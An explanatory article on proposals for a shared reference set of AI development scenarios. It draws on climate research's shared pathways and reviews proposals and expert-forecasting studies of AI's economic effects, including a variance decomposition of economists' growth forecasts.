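# Proposals for a Shared, Regularly Updated Set of AI Scenarios

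## Scenarios, reference sets and the climate example

A shared set of AI scenarios is a small group of written accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop, which many separate studies would use as their starting assumptions. Any study of AI's effects on jobs, national security or government has to assume something about what AI systems will be able to do and when. Research teams usually make their own assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. If two teams disagree about unemployment in 2030, the cause may be different economic reasoning or only different assumptions about AI. Some researchers and public bodies have therefore called for a common, regularly updated set. They often cite climate research, where specialists in many fields have used shared scenarios for decades.

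### Scenario, forecast, reference set

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, given stated assumptions, and need not be a prediction. A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, usually with a probability. A reference set is a small group of scenarios that many studies use as common starting assumptions. People confuse the three because the same story about AI can be used as a scenario, as a forecast or as part of a reference set.

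In 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. They range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The introduction to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes all five, including the take-off, as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policy, and adds that they "are not predictions".

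Suppose a forecaster reads the take-off story and gives it a 15 percent chance of coming true (an invented figure). That estimate is a forecast, and it can be tested against events, at least over a run of similar forecasts. The scenario only describes a possible future, so it would not be wrong if 2030 arrived without a take-off. It would be a bad scenario if its parts contradicted each other, or if it were so far-fetched that preparing for it wasted time.

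Two research teams then use the story. A labour economist asks how many office jobs would disappear by 2030 if AI took off in this way, and a security analyst asks how much faster attackers would find holes in software. Both take the AI capabilities and dates from the story without changing them. The story now belongs to a reference set because other people use it this way, although its text is the same. A minister can read the two results as descriptions of one world, in which the job losses and the attacks happen together. Neither team needed the forecaster's 15 percent estimate. If the forecaster raises it to 40 next month, the minister has more reason to worry about both findings, but nobody has to redo the studies.

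Researchers usually write their own scenarios for each study. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), for example, presents four scenarios for 2030 that combine the advance of AI with the readiness of the workforce. That pairing is sensible for a jobs study, but a security analyst has little use for workforce readiness and would probably write different scenarios. The two studies would then start from different pictures of AI.

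Teams that want a ready-made baseline can choose from more than one. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four scenarios as a baseline for analysing AI's impacts. GO-Science hopes its five scenarios will serve as a shared baseline across the UK government. Someone comparing a labour study based on the OECD's four scenarios with a security study based on GO-Science's five would still need to do some work to match the two sets.

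Climate researchers distinguish scenarios from forecasts in much the same way. In *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) define a scenario as a "plausible, comprehensive, integrated and consistent description of how the future might unfold" and deliberately attach no probability to it. Some judgment of likelihood still goes into choosing a set of scenarios, however. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newest scenarios for climate models and also decline to give probabilities. But they include a scenario only if its likelihood is more than negligible, and they expect their highest and lowest emissions cases to be less likely than the ones in between.

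### How climate research divides up the future

Climate research needs common assumptions because its specialists depend on each other's results. One group runs models of the physical climate. Another studies what a changed climate does to people and ecosystems, and how they might adapt. A third uses integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and land use, to work out where emissions come from and what it would cost to cut them. Shared scenarios let these groups connect their work, according to van Vuuren and colleagues (2013), and make published studies easier to compare. They also spare a researcher studying crop yields, for example, from having to invent a global population projection.

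The framework that came out of this, after about a decade of work, keeps three things apart: society, greenhouse gases and climate policy.

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how society could develop this century, each consisting of a narrative and a set of numbers. The designers chose the five by working backwards from the outcome that climate researchers care about. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper with the same main title, defines that outcome as how hard a society would find it to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). The narratives then describe what sort of society would face each combination of the two.

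| Pathway | The society it describes | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Growth uses fewer resources and inequality falls | Low | Low |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Past trends broadly continue | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Nationalism, slow growth, less investment in education | High | High |
| SSP4, inequality | A connected high-tech economy beside poor, low-tech ones | Low | High |
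| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Fast growth on abundant fossil fuels, strong health and education | High | Low |

*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers turned each narrative into numbers. Groups of experts translated the narratives into tables of assumptions for modellers. Demographers produced one population projection per pathway. Three teams of economists projected gross domestic product (GDP), and the organisers picked one team's figures as the standard. Six integrated assessment models then calculated energy use, land use and emissions from the same population and GDP figures.

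The resulting worlds differ widely. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and 12.6 billion in SSP3. Average yearly income per person reaches almost $140,000 in SSP5 and stays around $20,000 in SSP3 (in 2005 dollars, adjusted for local prices).

Greenhouse gases have separate pathways, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy that human activity adds to the climate system, in watts per square metre. The original four are RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The lowest corresponds to about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent and the highest to about 1,350. A climate model takes the greenhouse gases and land use from one of these pathways and calculates effects such as temperature and rainfall.

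The separation works because different societies can end up with similar forcing. A rich world with strict climate policy and a poorer one with little industry might both reach a forcing of 4.5. Climate modellers can therefore run their computationally demanding simulations once per concentration pathway, and other researchers can combine the results with descriptions of several societies.

The remaining part, shared climate policy assumptions, specifies, for example, whether governments use a uniform carbon tax or technology standards, when they start, and which countries take part. The SSPs include no new climate policy and no damage from climate change. O'Neill and colleagues concede that such a world may not be plausible, but say they left these out deliberately.

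The SSPs leave out climate policy for the same reason that a medical trial has a control group. A researcher who wants to know what a carbon tax does needs a version of the world without the tax that is otherwise identical. If SSP2 already included a carbon tax, the researcher would only be comparing two carbon taxes. The SSPs can still include other policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2013) sort policies by their main purpose, so an energy policy that a government would adopt for reasons other than climate counts as part of the society the scenario describes, not as climate policy.

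Strictly speaking, an SSP is only one part of a scenario. The 2013 papers call it a pathway and use "scenario" for the full combination of a society, a forcing level and a set of policies. Some combinations don't work. For example, many of the models that Riahi and colleagues used could not get forcing down to 2.6 W/m² in the societies where cutting emissions is hard.

The newest edition of the emissions scenarios for climate models, a set of seven released in 2026, changed the reference case. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, written for the news site Carbon Brief, that the designers dropped scenarios with no climate policy. The benchmark is now a "medium" scenario that keeps climate policies as they stood in 2025, while other scenarios assume that governments strengthen their policies or roll them back. Most of the climate models will also start from carbon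 dioxide emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves. The scenarios still use the SSPs' descriptions of society, with population and economic figures that researchers updated in 2024. A reference case can therefore include climate policy, as long as it is fixed and everyone compares against it.

### Two studies, one pathway

Suppose one team wants to estimate the cost of limiting warming to about 2°C, another wants to estimate how much harm that would prevent, and both choose SSP2.

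The cost team starts from the SSP2 reference case, in which population peaks at 9.4 billion and yearly carbon dioxide emissions double over the century. It adds climate policies to the model until forcing in 2100 falls to 2.6 watts per square metre, the level consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. Its result is the extra cost compared with the reference case.

The harm team assumes the same population and incomes in two climates, one from the 6.0 pathway and one from the 2.6 pathway. It counts how many people run short of water in each, and the difference is the harm avoided.

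Even if the teams have never spoken to each other, their results can be compared, because the study of costs and the study of benefits assume the same population. A reader can weigh the costs against the benefits without checking whether one team assumed three billion more people than the other.

If the harm team had picked SSP3, the results would no longer fit together, and the error could be enormous. Projected exposure to climate risks among people vulnerable to poverty is 8 to 32 times greater under SSP3 than under SSP1, while going from 1.5°C to 2°C of warming roughly doubles the world's exposure to risks across several sectors. The choice of society can therefore affect projected exposure more than the choice of climate. It also affects projected costs. Riahi and colleagues found that the carbon price needed to reach 2.6 differed by about a factor of three from one SSP to another, so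 two economists might publish prices that far apart without disagreeing about climate policy.

The six models in that exercise produced a range of results for each SSP, even with identical population and GDP. Sharing these inputs makes the range easier to interpret, because it must come from how the models work and how each team read the narrative rather than from different guesses about population. Riahi and colleagues caution that the range still understates the real uncertainty, since six models are not many and some teams had not run all five pathways.

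By 2020, researchers had used the SSPs in more than 1,370 analyses of what drives climate change, what risks it brings and how to respond. Over half dealt with impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, mostly in farming, water and health, though a few looked at tourism or armed conflict. More than 700 combined an SSP with a concentration pathway, as the designers intended.

Some of the papers in the headline count borrowed little from the scenarios. More than 890 used the population figures and more than 780 used GDP, but just over 580 drew on the narratives. Two studies that share only population figures are comparable only in that respect. Researchers also used some scenarios more than others. SSP2, the middle-of-the-road society, accounted for 30 percent of the use of societies, and 8.5, the highest concentration pathway, accounted for 29 percent of the use of climates.

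## Who has asked for shared AI scenarios, and what they asked for

Few people have explicitly asked for an AI counterpart to the SSPs. Most calls are for something related, such as a common report on the evidence, a common model or a common way of asking questions. But two studies can cite the same report or run the same model and still assume different futures.

### An IPCC for AI predictions

The earliest call is Trevor Klee's essay *The AGI prediction community needs an IPCC report*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The essay is undated, but it mentions the "very recent financial troubles" of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022.

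Klee complains that people who try to predict AGI keep writing long individual theories based on few facts. Without a consensus model, they can't agree on which facts are missing, and if someone predicted the date correctly, nobody else would believe it. Klee wants one report that everybody can refer to and build on. It would contain consensus data and models for predicting AI progress, and cover AI's present effects and ways to reduce the harm. A policymaker could look up the expert view, and a blogger who spotted a gap could write to the maintainers. If a new technique changed everyone's expectations, the maintainers would adjust one of the models.

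The essay proposes that a small group of respected people from universities and business set up the organisation, and that a paid core team write the first edition in about six months. Klee estimates that $1.5 million would pay 15 expert writers $75,000 each and leave $375,000 for extra authors. The essay suggests seeking the money from the FTX Future Fund, which closed after FTX collapsed in November 2022.

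Much of the rest comes from the IPCC's own practice. The report would have separate parts on predictions and impacts, and a short summary for policymakers. It would distinguish uncertainty about data from uncertainty about models, and would use words that stand for probability ranges instead of exact percentages. The IPCC's "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 percent. Klee thinks a forecaster who gives AGI a 60 percent chance by 2043 is claiming the precision of a weather forecast without justification.

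In the essay, Klee discusses scenarios only as one feature of a good report. The IPCC gives a range of timelines under different assumptions, such as warming in 2050 if emissions peak in 2020 or in 2040. Klee likes this because people in 2040 can still use the model from 2020, whenever emissions actually peaked. A model of AI could likewise give separate results for, say, fast and slow growth in computing power. But Klee doesn't specify which assumptions to vary or how many cases to include, and a reference set consists mostly of those choices.

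Klee argues that a field as young as AI can still produce a consensus report, and cites climate science as a precedent. When climate scientists began to organise in the 1980s, they had three widely known pieces of evidence: measurements of rising carbon dioxide, data on how much of it the ocean had absorbed, and a 1956 model of its effect on temperature. In their first report, published in 1990, they conceded that the warming so far was no larger than natural variability. Later reports filled in much of what was missing.

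One reader of the essay replied that the IPCC had a better-defined question to answer. That seems right, because climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide in parts per million from the start, while AI researchers have no comparable unit for what an AI system can do. The same reader thought this made common standards even more necessary. That also seems right, but the lack of a unit makes a six-month deadline seem optimistic.

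Pouget and Dennis (2024) made the climate comparison again that August, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace titled *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They argue that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step towards international action. Like Klee, they are asking for an assessment, which reports research findings to governments. A reference set would instead give researchers common assumptions for their studies. Climate research has both, but an AI version of the IPCC could exist for years without making any two studies of unemployment easier to compare.

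### Adding AI to the climate scenarios

Climate researchers already had a reference set of scenarios, the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), but some noticed that AI was missing from it. In January 2024, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues called for the SSPs to take better account of emerging technologies, especially AI, in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, a commentary in the journal One Earth. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where most of the team worked, they argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

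This is a call to extend a reference set, which has a practical advantage over starting afresh because many studies already use the SSPs. But the designers chose the five societies with climate questions in mind, and someone studying cyberattacks would choose differently. The SSPs also run to 2100, while many of the questions governments ask about AI concern the next five years. In a statement that SEI published, Carlsen suggested that AI systems could help, since they might come to forecast their own development more accurately than people forecast theirs.

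Two of the commentary's four authors have since begun the work with other researchers. Their paper *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues) projects how far digital technologies would reshape society and the economy in each pathway, using statistical models calibrated to historical evidence from 62 countries. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) projects how much electricity data centres will need. Both papers add detail to the five societies without changing them. That approach suits gradual change, but historical evidence offers little guidance if AI starts to do things that no earlier technology did.

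*The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap*, a study of the United Nations' development goals, kept AI separate from the societies. It combined each of the five SSPs with high, medium and low AI development, which gave 15 combinations for 2025 to 2060. This resembles the way climate researchers separate societies from greenhouse gases. The point that Carlsen and colleagues raised also applies here. Each SSP includes GDP as a driver, so if AI affects GDP, researchers have to decide whether the high-AI and low-AI versions of a society should still have the same GDP.

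Seven researchers, including Amy Luers, Jonathan Koomey and Eric Horvitz, made a narrower but more complete request in Nature in April 2024. They called for scenarios of AI's effect on greenhouse gas emissions. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Will AI help or harm the planet?* (2024) describes a set of "policy-driven" scenarios that would quantify the effects of AI's expansion under a range of assumptions. Owen Gaffney, one of the seven and a co-founder of the initiative, wants an international consortium of climate researchers, policymakers and large technology companies to explore them. The request therefore defines the scenarios' subject and form, and suggests who might maintain them. But they would cover only AI's effect on emissions, and a labour economist could reuse them only if they also described what the AI systems can do.

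Two years later, long-term models of energy, the economy and the climate still rarely represented AI computing explicitly, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*. They added AI computing in the United States to one such model. The preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* likewise reports that recent assessments of how to cut emissions omit AI's effects, and it uses expert judgment to build a new scenario framework to 2040. Each approach is sensible, but separate approaches could leave climate research with incompatible assumptions about AI, a problem the SSPs helped it avoid for population and income.

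### Scenarios for AI governance

People worried about catastrophic risk ran the most developed programme of scenario research in these years. In *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) introduced a non-profit institute with a team of ten and complained of "a serious dearth of research" into AI scenarios, including their likelihood and causes. The institute promised two major technical reports on the subject that year.

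In April 2024 Convergence Analysis published a research agenda called AI Clarity. Its researchers planned to collect existing AI scenarios and identify the parameters on which they differ, such as the arrival date of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did). They would then combine these parameters in new ways to generate more scenarios. They would also collect strategies for AI safety and governance, and recommend those that reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. They planned to focus especially on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, because society would have little time to adapt.

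The institute chose scenarios because it did not trust the forecasts. In a companion article on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where by one analysis the predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. It also cites a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, still disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction after months of debate. If the people best placed to give a probability can't agree, it makes sense to look for strategies that work in several futures. Convergence Analysis still sees a role for forecasting, because few strategies will work in every scenario and someone then has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

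This comes close to a programme for building a reference set. It is intended for researchers, policymakers and funders, and one stated hope is that they will agree more on the main safety issues. But the institute's own analysis gives a reason to doubt that one set can serve everybody. In the companion article, the institute argues that no single list of parameters is correct, because the right list depends on the question. The article describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. They needed to know how many companies or states would be developing AI, and whether those would compete or cooperate. Their variables allow 486 combinations, and many of the distinctions would be useless to someone forecasting wages.

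Convergence Analysis also warned in its agenda that detailed scenarios could reveal faster routes to advanced AI or attract investment to dangerous systems. It proposed to limit publication and focus on general insights over technical detail. This is reasonable for an institute advising governments, but it would be awkward for the maintainer of a common set, because other researchers would need to read the assumptions in order to adopt them.

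The agenda promised a series of blog posts but did not provide for fixed editions that a study could cite. The institute later tried out shared scenarios on a small scale at a conference on AI and the economy. *Conference Report Threshold 2030* describes how everyone at the conference used the same three scenarios as a reference set. The participants first wrote separately about how each scenario would affect the economy and society, producing more than 100 pages, and then did exercises in economic modelling and forecasting.

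The institute also founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that took part, says that researchers from civil society organisations met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. This probably improved the scenarios, but the researchers did not merge them, and the centre still published its own set.

### Models, questions and disagreement

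Economists have tended to share models. *GATE* (2025) presents an integrated assessment model of AI automation, built at the research organisation Epoch AI for policymakers, economists and AI researchers. In the model, more computing power and better algorithms make AI more capable. More capable AI takes over more work, which affects growth and investment. Users can explore a range of scenarios with the model.

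GATE lets many users put their own figures into the same model, whereas in climate research six models took the same population and GDP figures. Two teams using GATE would agree on how computing power turns into automation, but their estimates of future computing power might still differ tenfold. Their results would be easy to reconcile because each team could rerun the model with the other's figures. However, only economists whose questions fit the model would benefit.

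Anthropic, the AI company, has published economic scenarios to 2030 with a similar purpose. They show how wages, growth and unemployment would change under different assumptions about AI, and the stated aim is to make those outcomes comparable. Anyone can try the scenarios in an online tool. So far, the comparison works only within Anthropic's own model. Other studies would need to use the same assumptions about AI for their results to be comparable too.

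Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with civil society groups, uses scenarios to start discussion. Its steering committee for work on AI and jobs includes people who follow the technology and people who understand the power of workers. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* recommends scenarios because they give participants a concrete future to discuss when they might otherwise argue about probabilities. A scenario can serve this purpose without numbers or reuse after the meeting. Public bodies such as GO-Science and the OECD have gone ahead and published baselines.

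The fullest recent review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), does not go as far as calling for a shared set of scenarios. It examines how people forecast AGI and what governments should do with the results, but endorses no particular forecast. The researchers wrote it for RAND, an American policy research organisation, and had AI models draft most of the text while they directed and checked the work.

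Sarma and colleagues mainly advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to stop arguing over exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In the same way, planners should pick AI scenarios that are plausible, would matter greatly and lack adequate preparation. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would change under different investment or diplomatic policies. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that.

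All this requires scenarios from somewhere, and the review leaves agencies to supply them. It does describe several typical expert positions:

- AI progress continues on present methods, and AGI arrives between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.
- Present methods need some new ideas, and AGI arrives between the mid-2030s and the 2040s.
- Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, hits fundamental limits, and AGI takes until the 2050s or later.
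- AI improves quickly in the laboratory, but the economy changes slowly.

These could be the start of a reference set, though Sarma and colleagues use them to show which evidence should change whose mind. They say they have not worked out a detailed scenario of lasting stagnation, which a common set would probably need.

Small teams build the influential AI forecasting models, and outsiders rarely test them. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to rerun the models, vary the assumptions, look for ways the forecasts could fail and compare predictions with events. They would spread this work across universities, governments and civil society, and keep it separate from the AI companies whose future is being forecast. Their research agenda also includes a record comparing the assumptions in each leading model. They propose standard formats for forecasting questions, with fixed rules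 for deciding the answers.

The case for standard questions is strong. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although most readers would take the two events to be nearly the same. Two studies that both assume "AGI by 2040" may therefore be assuming quite different things, and a scenario set that left the term undefined would hide the difference.

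A record of assumptions would take less work to produce than a reference set, and researchers could keep using the models they prefer. Readers could use it to find out why two studies' conclusions differ, but they would often have to redo the analysis to see how either study's conclusions would change under the other's assumptions.

Sarma and colleagues also disagree with Klee about consensus. Klee thinks the field is stuck because it has no agreed model. The RAND team wants competing models, and writes that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus". A reference set doesn't have to settle this argument, because researchers can study the same five futures while disagreeing about which one will happen, as long as nobody mistakes the list for a joint prediction.

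Each of these calls leaves at least one of three details unspecified: the structure of a common set, its maintainer or its revision schedule. Klee gives the most detail about staff and timing, but the proposal is for a report and sets a deadline only for the first edition. The 2025 and 2026 texts add tools and standards that a common set could use, but none calls for a single set of AI scenarios across economics, security and government.

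| Call | What people would share | Intended users | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee, about late 2022 | A report with consensus data and models | Policymakers, researchers, journalists and the public | A founding group, about 15 paid writers, a first edition in six months | Which scenarios to include, how often to revise |
| Carlsen and colleagues, January 2024 | The SSPs, with AI written in | Climate researchers | The existing framework to extend | Maintainer and timetable, in SEI's summary |
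| Convergence Analysis, March and April 2024 | AI scenarios, and strategies tested against them | Researchers, policymakers and funders | The steps of the work, two reports in 2024 | The final parameters, fixed versions, a revision schedule |
| Exponential Roadmap Initiative, April 2024 | Quantified scenarios of AI's effect on emissions | Climate researchers, policymakers and technology companies | The subject, an international consortium | The number of scenarios and the timetable, in the initiative's announcement |
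| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | A record of models' assumptions, standard forecasting questions | Forecasters and government planners, mainly in the United States | Independent validation across several institutions | Whether to have common scenarios, who would keep the record |

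## Whether shared scenarios make studies comparable or make them think alike

Supporters of a common set argue that researchers who study AI's effects assume different AI futures, which hides why their results disagree. They think common assumptions would let readers see why, and that this would be worth more than the variety lost when many people work from the same few scenarios. Economists have published enough forecasts to check the first half of this argument, and two groups of researchers have tried common scenarios on experts. Nobody seems to have tested the claim about variety directly, but psychologists have run relevant experiments.

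### How far the assumptions differ

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. By 2035, forecasts this far apart differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

The forecasters have different AI in mind. Daron Acemoglu, who made the lowest forecast, starts from an estimate that 20 percent of the tasks in American jobs are exposed to AI. Within ten years, employers would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, and would save 27 percent of the labour cost on each. Productivity would then be at most 0.71 percent higher after ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead suppose that AI can do every task within 20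 years. They get growth of about 18 percent a year, with wages falling by about 85 percent.

Cunningham (2025) complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a set of conference notes, that most academic forecasters assume AI's capabilities will not grow. Acemoglu, for example, extrapolates from what AI can already do.

Researchers assume different AI futures, and Cunningham thinks this mostly explains why their results differ. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes the diagnosis: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists who agreed about what AI could do would largely agree about growth.

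Rough arithmetic suggests that the economics matters too. If AI could profitably do every task and the rest of Acemoglu's figures stayed the same, the productivity gain over ten years would rise from 0.71 percent to about 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year. If AI also saved the whole cost of the labour it replaced, instead of 27 percent of it, the gain would be about 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year, which is still only a quarter of Korinek and Suh's figure.

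Acemoglu's method is meant for small changes, so these numbers are not a forecast. But Acemoglu would probably not arrive at 18 percent just by adopting Korinek and Suh's assumption about AI. Their result also depends on how they think an economy behaves once machines can replace workers and labour no longer limits output. A reader can see that the two forecasts start from different assumptions about AI, but would have to redo the analysis to find out how much of the gap this explains.

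The loose meaning of "AGI" makes this harder, and Cunningham writes that there is no standard way to define what AI can do. Cunningham thinks the best concrete measure is probably the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR, which tracks how long a task AI can complete by itself. An economist could then ask what happens when AI can do a one-month task, which is a clearer question than what happens after AGI. But METR's measure comes from software tasks, so an economist who studies nursing would need a different one. Cunningham's own favourite is growth in cost-efficiency, measured by figures such as transistor density and corn yield. This growth should speed up once AI becomes useful.

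Better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The only way to find out how much disagreement would remain is to give people the same AI scenario and compare their conclusions.

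### Thirty people in Boston

Threshold 2030, the conference that Convergence Analysis and Metaculus held in Boston in October 2024, came close to doing this. It brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters for two days and gave them three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030:

- AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024. They mostly respond to directions and don't act independently.
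- AI systems outperform people on 95 percent of well-defined tasks, but they are worse at combining tasks and dealing with people, and still need oversight.
- AI systems outperform people at all cognitive work and can replace the worker in nearly any job.

The organisers asked everyone to set aside their own expectations about AI and write about each scenario. Unemployment in these accounts ranged from modest in the first scenario to 40 percent in the third.

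On the second day the participants split into five groups, and each diagrammed causes and effects for a different subject: productivity, the spread of AI through the economy, inequality, developing countries, and quality of life. All five groups made numerical predictions for the third scenario, so readers can combine their results, as a reference set is meant to allow.

However, the scenario described what AI could do but left open how much people would use it, so two groups could agree on the AI and still picture quite different economies. The group working on the spread of AI thought that the share of cognitive work automated by 2030 would depend on regulation, cost, access and how well organisations put AI to use. The productivity group also treated slow adoption as a possible barrier.

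The conference also can't show how much disagreement the scenarios removed, because in the forecasting exercises that Metaculus ran, participants used their own expectations instead of the three scenarios. They forecast modest changes, with 9 percent fewer programmers in 2030 than in 2024, 6 percent more physicians and a stable labour share of income. Yet the same people had just described worlds with mass unemployment. Perhaps they thought those worlds unlikely, or perhaps writing a story about a future and putting a number on it take different kinds of thinking. Without forecasts for each scenario, there is no way to tell whether either explanation is right.

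An earlier workshop had a similar limitation. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave about 20 people the same four scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI takes off and whether companies and countries cooperate. But the participants mostly forecast developments that might lead to those scenarios, and on average only five or six people answered each question.

### Slow, moderate and rapid

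Karger and colleagues ran the larger and better trial between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked everyone to forecast the American economy, first without assuming a scenario and then under three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030.

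| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | It handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | They can unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | It can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | They do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
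| Rapid | AI does years of research in months or even days | It surpasses every freelance software engineer | They can help in any home or factory in the world |

The definitions solve some of the problems that Cunningham describes. They specify tasks and how long each would take a person. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios covered capabilities, not adoption, which regulation or social norms could delay. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the researchers work, was developing such capability scenarios when Cunningham wrote in October 2025.

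The economists' median forecasts rise with the speed of AI progress, though less than the descriptions might suggest. The table gives their forecasts for 2030, with growth as a yearly average for 2025 to 2029.

| Scenario | Average probability | GDP growth | Unemployment | Working hours assisted by generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 12.9% |
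| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| No scenario given | – | 2.5% | 5.0% | 10.1% |

The unemployment figures don't count people who give up looking for work. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The economists expect it to be 59.2 percent by 2050 in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues use the difference to estimate that rapid AI would take about 10 million people out of the workforce, though they expect some of the gap to reflect other differences between the two scenarios.

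Under rapid progress, the people from AI companies and policy organisations expected growth to reach 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent. Superforecasters expected 4.0 percent and the public 4.5 percent, so every group's forecast was far below 30 percent.

Economists still disagreed considerably after the researchers fixed a scenario for how good AI would be, and in the rapid scenario this made them disagree more. The middle half of their ordinary growth forecasts for the late 2020s ran from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. That range narrowed to 1.5 to 2.2 percent in the slow scenario but widened to 2.9 to 4.5 percent in the rapid one.

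Karger and colleagues also measured where the spread comes from. Many respondents had given a low, middle and high figure, from which the researchers worked out a full range of probabilities for each person. They then imagined choosing a scenario at random, weighted by how likely the group thought it, choosing an economist, and drawing a growth figure from that economist's range. Let Y be the growth figure and S the scenario. The total variance, a standard measure of spread, is

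Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. Each term splits into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among economists, giving four parts.

For growth in 2030, economists' uncertainty within a scenario accounts for 78.7 percent of the total, and disagreement among them within a scenario accounts for 16.1 percent. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen adds 4.9 percent, and disagreement about it adds 0.3 percent. If Cunningham were right about these economists, disagreement about which scenario will happen would be large and disagreement within a scenario would be small. The gap is even wider for the participation rate in 2050, where disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2 percent and disagreement within a scenario accounts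 for 39.7 percent.

This is good evidence against Cunningham's diagnosis, at least for the people in the survey. The economists also disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. But this disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't think AI progress affects growth very much. Based on the median forecasts, an economist certain of slow progress and one certain of rapid progress would be only 1.3 percentage points apart, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario alone span 1.6 points.

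The economists' written reasons also suggest that they disagree about how economies absorb technology. They mentioned that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and they pointed to ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

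Two limitations weaken the result somewhat. First, each scenario combines progress in thinking with progress in robotics, and some respondents may have imagined better AI than others under the same label. If so, part of the 16.1 percent is really disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues concede this but think the effect is small. Second, respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their ordinary forecasts, so Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario in the calculation. Disagreement over which of the two will happen therefore counts as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't matter much, since the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart.

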